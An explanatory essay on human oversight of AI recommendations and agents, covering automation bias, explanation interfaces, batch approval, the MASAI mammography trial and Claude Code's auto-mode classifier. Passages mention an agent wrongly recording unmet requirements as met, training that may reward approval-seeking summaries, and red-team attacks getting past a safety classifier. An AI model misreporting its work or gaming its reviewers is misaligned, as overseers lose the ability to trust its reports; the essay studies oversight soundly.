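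Over 3,002 decisions, people with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendation. The Foster School of Business' *AI in the Driver’s Seat?*, an account by one of the researchers, reports that adding written reasons increased agreement further, most of all when the AI recommended rejection. Both groups with AI made better decisions than people working alone, but those given reasons did no better than those given only the recommendation. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports a stronger conclusion from the same research, that people may decide worse with reasons than without them.

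"Better" here means closer to the judgments of four human experts, who supplied the benchmark according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*. If the experts undervalued an unusual proposal, rejecting it would count as correct. Lane and colleagues suspect that the written reasons made people reject more proposals of this kind.

People were swayed by how persuasive the reasons were and how consistent they were across the judging criteria. Lind's refusal would seem both persuasive and consistent, since nothing on the screen contradicted it.

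Expertise gives reviewers some protection against wrong AI advice. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. A persuasive explanation made lay people more likely to trust the AI's diagnosis whether or not it was right, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that physicians resisted wrong advice better and did best when they saw only the prediction. It adds that people often found vague or generic reasons more convincing, and relied more on the AI if they saw an explanation before forming their own view.

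Yet explanations can also reduce deference. According to *AI Watchdog*, the five experiments in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, with 731 participants in total, found that explanations do so only when checking the answer takes less effort than working it out. For example, a route drawn through a maze is easier to check than to find, because anyone can follow the line and see whether it hits a wall.

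*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* found something similar with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 correcting spelling and grammar. The researchers withheld part of the explanation from some participants to make them think. These participants followed fewer wrong suggestions than those given no explanation, but those given the full explanation followed fewer still.

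In such tasks, the screen shows everything a person needs to do the check. Someone screening health proposals, however, can't check within a few minutes whether a project will work, so a paragraph of reasons mostly gives them more claims to take on trust. An explanation of Lind's refusal is useful only to the extent that it gives the handler evidence they can check.

### Evidence beside the claim

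In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), employees of a large technology company checked answers from an AI agent that browses the web. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. It could get this wrong by guessing the price of a child's ticket if it hadn't found it.

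The researchers first compared three summaries of the agent's work: a flowchart of its steps, a text whose phrases linked to screenshots, and a list of requirements and assumptions, also linked to screenshots. Twelve people judged 23 wrong answers with each design. They spotted 9 with the flowchart (39%), 12 with the linked text (52%) and 15 with the list (65%). The list took about nine minutes per wrong answer and the linked text about five, including time spent thinking aloud. Each design came with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

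Even with links to the evidence, some participants didn't view every screenshot when several supported one statement. Others approved a wrong answer because the screen showed evidence for it. One complained that the links let them check only the path the agent had taken, when other websites might disagree. CORA, the dermatology assistant that cites its sources, had the same weakness.

The researchers then put the list, links and highlighted evidence into one interface and tested it on 12 new people. Overall accuracy was 73% with the old interface and 77% with the new one, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the two extra correct judgments came from wrongly rejecting fewer good answers with the new one.

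With the new interface, people who spotted an error took 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they approved a wrong answer, their confidence also rose, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. If an organisation asked its reviewers whether the interface helped, they would probably say yes with enthusiasm.

Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task, which may have hidden a benefit of the new interface. Several said they wouldn't go to that trouble in everyday life. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that people who see an AI summary in search results are less likely to click on the links below it.

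People sometimes have a reason to avoid an AI's explanation. The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes a study by Alex Chan in which people deciding on loans were happy to use AI predictions but avoided explanations that might force them to confront unfairness in a profitable choice. A claims handler with a quota has a similar reason not to open the explanation.

None of these studies measures how often reviewers open sentence-level links in a working sign-off. The insurer could check its own logs and set the links to open automatically if nobody was using them. The links would still have to lead to the right page. If every sentence in Lind's summary linked to the words that supported it, the mention of staining would link to page one of the plumber's report, and nothing would link to the explanation on page two.

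### What the summary left out, and the case against approving

A list of omitted facts addresses that problem. Lin and colleagues report that OmitEHR, the tool that learned from clinicians' old summaries, can produce such a list in under 20 seconds for 3 to 13 cents. In the earlier review, at least one clinician confirmed more than half of its strongest flags, a far better ratio than for the sepsis warnings.

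But nobody has given the list to the clinicians who sign and measured whether they catch more errors. They might ignore it after a few weeks, particularly if almost every summary arrives with ten flags. They might also assume that anything absent from the list is safe, as some clinicians may have done when an AI system withheld its uncertain advice. The nearest evidence comes from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, which included a list of requirements and assumptions. Participants liked that the list showed what the agent had failed to find, and two of them used the assumptions to spot errors.

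A machine could also write the best case against approval. In the earlier study of people reporting illegal posts, arguments for and against several laws helped participants a great deal when the AI was wrong. But those participants were choosing a law, and it isn't clear that a professional who has read hundreds of machine-written objections would still take the next one seriously.

The model raising the objection also has to read the original file, because from Lind's summary alone it could raise little more than a general doubt about the plumber. With the whole report, it could point to page two, which would give the reviewer missing context as well as a reason not to defer. A model that always has to object will also produce weak objections to sound refusals, so a trial would need to count false alarms.

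### Ticks, scores and disagreements

Warnings can help reviewers decide where to look, as the traffic light may have done for physicians in the trial described earlier. That light was based on a separate assessment, whereas many displays show the system's own estimate of its confidence.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final interface put a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross beside each requirement, based on the agent's own account of what it had done. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a green tick. The researchers think these ticks may have contributed to people's higher confidence in wrong answers, and one participant said the system always seemed "100% confident".

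Restoring the 91% confidence score to Lind's summary would also have made the handler more comfortable with the refusal, because the score reflected how well the intake fields matched the exclusion.

Showing her disagreements between the stages wouldn't have helped either, because the recommender and the checker worked from the same fields and agreed. It might have helped if one stage had read the full report. No trial has directly tested showing such disagreements to the person who signs. A trial would have to include errors on which all the stages agree, since reviewers may learn to relax when they see no disagreement.

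### Approving a plan or a batch

If people stop reading after fifty prompts, one remedy is to ask them less often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that people cannot approve every action in a long chain. It recommends approval at selected points, monitoring and batch review, with fewer approvals for agents that have proved reliable.

Asking reviewers for fewer approvals may reduce inattention, but it can also leave them with less context. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later action. A plan to "delete old test files" may be sensible even if the command that follows names the wrong folder. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, but that doesn't show whether they would catch such a command.

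People also miss errors in the plan itself. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and a draft that followed it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving their final verdict, one group had to say what a step in the plan assumed, another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed, a third did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

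People who considered the assumptions gave the most accurate feedback. After correction for multiple comparisons, their advantage was clear only over the "what if" group, not over the people who had clicked "Proceed". The prompts didn't noticeably increase reported workload. Participants found the "what if" prompt more helpful, although the group that received it was the least accurate.

A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, gives the opposite result, with the assumptions group significantly less accurate than the control group. It exactly reverses the raw ranking of the four groups and also reverses which tasks were harder. This may be because the outcome variable was coded backwards, in which case the analysis would support the assumptions prompt. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the study only weakly supports adding either prompt.

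Plans can make errors easier to excuse. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' comparison of summaries, people often justified approving a wrong answer by saying the agent's process looked reasonable. They did worst with the flowchart, which emphasized that process most.

Batch review has a different advantage, because related actions can look harmless one at a time. Suppose an agent copies a customer file to a shared folder and, forty steps later, makes the folder public. A reviewer who sees both steps together is more likely to notice the problem. But if the agent finishes the batch before the review, it may already have exposed the file. Grouping cases also doesn't ensure that anyone reads them, as Cigna's doctors showed when they reviewed denials in batches of fifty. No trial here compares catch rates for the same actions shown in a batch and shown separately.

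Relaxing approvals for reliable agents also requires a way to measure reliability that doesn't depend on the approvals. If reviewers miss nine errors in ten, an agent can look reliable and be given more freedom because its reviewers are inattentive.

### The call for friction, and ways around it

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi combine many of these ideas in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026). They argue that overseeing agents weakens the skills that oversight needs. People who mostly approve agents' work get less practice at doing the work themselves, seeking evidence and questioning answers, so they become less able to step in when something unusual happens.

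Their remedy is "cognitive scaffolding", support for the reviewer's thinking that developers build into the software and organisations build into the job. The software can record the reviewer's view before showing the machine's, let reviewers choose when to see the machine's answer, and ask at risky moments what assumption an approval depends on. They also recommend batch review and automated checks, so that people can focus on decisions that need judgment.

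They also worry about training. If a developer treats approvals as signs of success, and tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim. The software would then become better at getting approval without becoming more accurate. This is plausible, but their paper presents an argument and a list of remedies, and does not test the remedies together.

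One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. The three reply that authorising an agent's actions is different from evaluating pages a search engine returns, and that agents often act faster than anyone can follow. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will be enough. The three agree that these would help, but say that reading explanations takes attention reviewers are already short of, and that explanations can mislead.

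A more practical difficulty is that people get around friction. The paper concedes that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, and in Anthropic's usage data, about half of active command-line users had written rules to skip some permission prompts. Making a prompt compulsory stops people from switching it off, but a handler who must type a reason before approving can still enter "reviewed, agree" without thinking, or have software enter it.

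This is a reason to use friction sparingly and to test it over months. The insurer could show the assumptions prompt for a random half of its planted errors and compare the catch rates after three months, when the novelty has worn off. It would need about 95 planted errors in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 40% to 60%. It would also need known good cases to measure false alarms.

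## Changes to the pipeline around the reviewer

A better display still shows the reviewer only what the earlier stages send. The best evidence that changing those stages can work comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram.

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested using software to decide how many radiologists read each scan. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the other, software scored each scan's risk of cancer from 1 to 10. Scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists, and nearly all the others went to one.

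| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

With AI, radiologists did 44% less reading and found 76 more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms.

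Screening can pick up slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers isn't enough to show a benefit. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand that they needed to rule out an increase of 20%, and they narrowly did so, but the result doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers.

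The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Screening with AI found 338 of 420 cancers (80.5%), compared with 262 of 355 (73.8%) without it. These percentages measure the whole chain because they count cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed, although some of the interval cancers probably grew after the scan. An insurer has no such figure, because customers whose claims it wrongly refuses may never complain, whereas a missed cancer usually comes to light eventually.

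### Why this filter left the review intact

A radiologist read every original scan, not a summary of it. The software could skip the second reading but not the first, so it could not clear a woman by itself.

Radiologists saw the risk score from the start but were instructed to read the scan before turning on the marks that circled suspicious spots. The score indicated roughly how common cancer was among similar scans, and showing it was meant to make radiologists more suspicious of high-scoring scans and less suspicious of low-scoring ones. The decision rule described earlier depends on this information.

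The radiologists also overruled the software. It marked 655 scans as extra-high risk, and the radiologists were instructed to recall all of these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They recalled only 38.9%. Recalling all of the women marked extra-high risk would have sent another 400 for further tests, a large number compared with the 772 false alarms in the whole group. Difficult scans could also go to a consensus meeting of two radiologists.

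The trial tested all of this together, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the sorting, the scores or the marks. It used one AI product and 16 mostly very experienced radiologists, in a country that recalls few women. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's three analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis.

The result is also harder to apply to routine use because the radiologists kept practising without AI. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read. Radiologists at a clinic that used the software for every scan would lose that practice. England has started a much larger trial, with nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

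The other changes to the pipeline have weaker support:

| Change | Best evidence |
|---|---|
| Software chooses one or two human readers | Randomised trial |
| Software settles low-risk scans alone | Trial of both methods on the same women, not randomised |
| People check random samples of settled cases | Only argued for |
| Second reader works independently | Observed in use |
| Severity and reversibility decide who reviews | Only argued for |
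| Limits on submissions | Simple limits observed in use, full proposal only argued for |
| Automatic blocks replace routine approvals | Observed in use, plus the company's own experiment |
| Rejection when time runs out | Only argued for |
| No quota penalty for objecting | Only argued for |
| Route to someone who can change an earlier stage | Observed in use |
| Feedback on outcomes | Observed in use, separate effect unknown |

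### Checking the cases that software settles

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that removed the last human reader from low-risk scans. The study applied both this method and standard double reading to the same 31,301 women, so radiologists also read the scans the software would have decided alone.

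With AI, radiologists had 63.6% less work and the detection rate rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, according to an abstract republished by the Institut national du cancer (2026). But recalls rose by 14.8%, and the trial couldn't show that this was within its preset limit. The filter therefore saved more work than MASAI's did, but more women were called back. The researchers could check the software's decisions against standard readings of the same scans. A clinic that adopted the filter would no longer have those readings.

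Updates make a continuing check more important, because they can reduce one kind of miss and leave another unchanged. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a commercial model on past Norwegian scans. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. A filter that cleared every scan below the top score would have missed about 13% of these cancers before the update and 6.5% after it. For interval cancers, both versions gave the top score to only about 45%.

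An organisation that can't review everything twice could send people a random sample of the settled cases with their full files. Suppose an insurer settles 20,000 claims a year automatically and gets 100 of them wrong. A sample of 200 has a 37% chance of containing none of the mistakes, and a sample of 600 has a 5% chance. Finding no mistakes in 600 files would therefore only show, with 95% confidence, that the insurer makes fewer than about 100 a year. At 20 minutes a file, checking 600 would take 200 hours.

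The insurer could draw more of the sample from large or unusual claims, but it should choose some at random, because the software can make a high-confidence mistake on a claim that looks ordinary. It could also mix the sampled files into the normal queue without marking them, since handlers who knew that software had already settled these claims might expect to find no mistakes.

### A second reader who doesn't see the first verdict

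Two reviewers are most useful when they miss different things. If the second reviewer can see the first one's decision, they may repeat the first one's mistake.

Screening programmes differ on whether the second radiologist can see the first one's decision. Germany requires two independent radiologists for each mammogram, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. At Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden, the second radiologist can see the first one's decision, as *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes. If either flags a scan, two radiologists discuss it. Both systems are workable in routine use, but that doesn't show which one finds more cancers.

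Software can also be the independent reader. In ScreenTrustCAD, a study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, so it couldn't influence their first opinions. A high enough AI score then sent the scan to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected it for discussion.

Keeping readers independent of the AI may also mean they find fewer cancers. Hernström and colleagues cite two studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which one radiologist plus AI found 4% to 5% more cancers than two radiologists. In MASAI, the increase was 29%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that different software may explain the gap, or that MASAI's radiologists benefited from seeing the AI's information as they read. Comparisons between separate trials are unreliable, but these results are a reason not to assume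 that hiding the AI's opinion is always better.

Giving every claim two independent reviews would double an insurer's review work. MASAI's software gave the top score to 7.2% of scans. If an insurer with 20,000 reviews a year gave second reviews to the same share of its claims, it would add about 1,400 reviews instead of 20,000.

### Deciding which cases need a person

In software, the question is which changes an AI agent could review without a person. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested review agents on 1,000 past changes from 98 open-source projects and another 800 from a large company. Each change contained a bug that people later confirmed. The agents could search the whole project and weren't told that there was a bug.

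The best agent identified 71.9% of the open-source bugs in its first five findings. A model released about five months earlier reached 47.7% at best. Agents did up to 25.5% worse on the company's code, where 23% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. They also did worse on large changes.

Access to the evidence did not ensure that agents found the bug. Agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of the runs that Yang and colleagues analysed, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In one case, a code comment and the description of the change both stated what the code was supposed to do, and every model accepted this although the code did something else.

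Yang and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports leaving people out only for narrow changes with minor consequences. That is sensible, but the benchmark didn't test a system for routing cases or measure whether anyone could undo the mistakes. Its results also complicate the idea that serious cases should go to people because people judge them better, since human reviewers were better than the agents at catching maintainability problems but worse at catching severe bugs.

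A stronger reason to use both human reviewers and agents is that they miss different bugs. Human reviewers had caught half of the benchmark's bugs before the change went into the product, and people discovered the other half later. The best agent caught 64.2% of the later half, so together they caught 50% + (50% × 64.2%), or 82.1%. The human figure of 50% comes from how the researchers built the benchmark, so 82.1% doesn't predict what a real team would catch. The agent's 64.2% is more informative because it shows how often the agent caught bugs that human reviewers had missed.

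It can be hard to tell from an action alone whether it can be undone. One common programming command discards all unsaved changes, which is harmless if the developer has just saved everything but can otherwise destroy a day's work. Anthropic's classifier therefore checks the state of the project before it classifies such a command.

A wrong refusal like Lind's can be reversed on appeal. But Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal its automated denials, so an insurer should treat most refusals as final when it decides which cases need human review. Wrongly paying a €40 claim costs the insurer €40 and doesn't harm the customer.

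### Limiting what arrives

Even well-chosen cases can exceed the time people have to review them. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, proposes limits for fields where anyone can submit work, such as patent applications, court filings and scientific papers. If *V* is the number of submissions, *L* the time each one needs and *C* the reviewers' available time, proper review requires

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*.

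Reviewers tend to become more lenient when they have too little time. Naito cites a study of patent examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. They searched less, granted more patents, and granted patents that were less likely to be valid.

Hiring more reviewers delays overload only briefly if the work keeps growing. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity delays overload by ln 2 / ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years. Limiting submissions acts directly on growth. If capacity stays the same, halving the growth rate to 15% nearly doubles the time left before overload.

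Under the proposal, an institution would fix its total review time at, say, 100 hours a week. Work that reviewers hadn't finished would wait until the next week instead of going through. Each submitter would have an allowance, and a formula would identify unusually heavy submissions by counting features such as pages, claims and references. Exceeding the allowance or sending in one of these heavy submissions would trigger a waiting period that a real, identified person had to serve.

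Simple limits already exist. In 2026, the preprint server arXiv began capping each submitter at two papers a month. Naito's full design exists only in theory and simulation. In the simulations, it delayed overload by a median of three years compared with improving review capacity alone. In most runs, this advantage disappeared if the design's effect on the load faded within about six years, which could happen as people learned to get around the formula.

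The time limit protects reviewers but not the people waiting for a decision. Suppose 12 handlers can properly review 480 claims a day and 500 arrive. After 100 working days, 2,000 claims are waiting, or just over four days' work, and the queue keeps growing. Managers can now see the shortage of handlers, which is better than having careless approvals hide it, but Lind still waits longer for her money.

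A software company can control how many changes its agents submit, while an insurer has no such control over its customers' burst hoses. At the company where pull requests per reviewer doubled, managers could have limited the agents' output to what the reviewers had time to check, but they would have had to give up some of the extra output they had adopted AI to get.

### Blocking instead of asking

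Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approvals with the classifier that outperformed human testers. The classifier is designed never to approve some dangerous actions, such as sending company code or passwords to an outside destination. To perform one of these, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, which is a deliberate step rather than one more click on "approve".

The argument for this is that it frees people's attention for decisions they care about, such as whether to approve plans, which Claude Code's users reject much more often than commands. But people may use that attention for something else. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers ship about 25% more pull requests. These users may have been more productive anyway, but if auto mode caused the increase, they have used some of the saved attention to produce more code for colleagues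 to review.

The work that remains may also be harder. Nuro, one of the customers Anthropic describes, runs research agents overnight and has their finished changes ready for review by morning. The engineer has to judge the whole result instead of answering a long series of small questions, and Yang's review agents struggled with large changes.

The argument against automatic blocking is that reviewers need practice, and the fall in unassisted polyp detection described earlier is some evidence for this. But clicking through permission prompts can't provide much practice. People probably learn more by working out an answer themselves. A company could therefore remove the prompts and still give developers some tasks without AI, much as MASAI's radiologists spent some sessions reading alone. Whether this would preserve developers' skills is untested.

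### What happens after an objection

Reviewers should be able to object easily, and their objections should be followed up. In MASAI, radiologists using AI sent 3.8% of scans to a consensus meeting, compared with 3.7% for those working without it, so the software doesn't seem to have made them less willing to ask for a second opinion. The meeting also meant that a radiologist with a vague doubt didn't have to decide alone whether to ignore it or recall the woman.

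When a reviewer runs out of time, the system could treat the recommendation as rejected. For Lind, this would have to mean holding back the recommendation to refuse her claim, because refusing the claim itself would make her lose without anyone having read her file. Suppose 50 recommendations run out of time and one of them is wrong. Holding them all delays 49 sound decisions to stop one bad one, so it is worthwhile only if approving a wrong recommendation does more than 49 times as much harm as delaying a sound one. That may be true of a command that could delete a customer database, but it is unlikely to be true of a €40 claim. Carrying the case over to the next day, as Naito suggests, keeps the delay short if the queue is under control.

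Quotas can unintentionally discourage objections. If approving a claim takes 4 minutes and objecting takes 12, a handler with a target of 15 claims an hour falls two claims behind with every objection. Counting minutes spent on review instead of claims closed would remove this penalty. It would also give slow handlers less reason to hurry, so managers would still need to measure catch rates and false alarms.

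A reviewer's objection is sometimes more about an earlier stage of the pipeline than about a single case. Facebook's reviewers could restore the Colombian cartoon but could not remove it from the bank. Anthropic had a more effective arrangement with Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety. Apollo found attacks that got past the classifier and reported them to the people who could change it. After the changes, Apollo tested the classifier again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The revised classifier caught about half of the attacks that the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the original had caught.

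An insurer could do the same with Lind's claim. Her handler would report the staining field to the person responsible for the intake form, who would add a place for the cause of the damage. Someone else would then test the new form on claims its designer hadn't seen, to check that the change works for more than Lind's file.

Reviewers also need to learn how their decisions turned out. The MASAI trial provides weak evidence that this helps. Among the first 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, according to Sánchez. These rates and the final totals imply that screening found roughly 95 cancers with AI and 60 without among the remaining women, a much larger relative difference. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to work with the software, partly by seeing the results of further tests on the women they recalled. Chance could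 also explain the change.

Reviewers need feedback on the mistakes they let through as well as the decisions they got right. An insurer could find some of these mistakes through its random checks and successful appeals. Without the checks, Lind's handler would hear about the wrong refusal only if Lind appealed and someone passed on the result.
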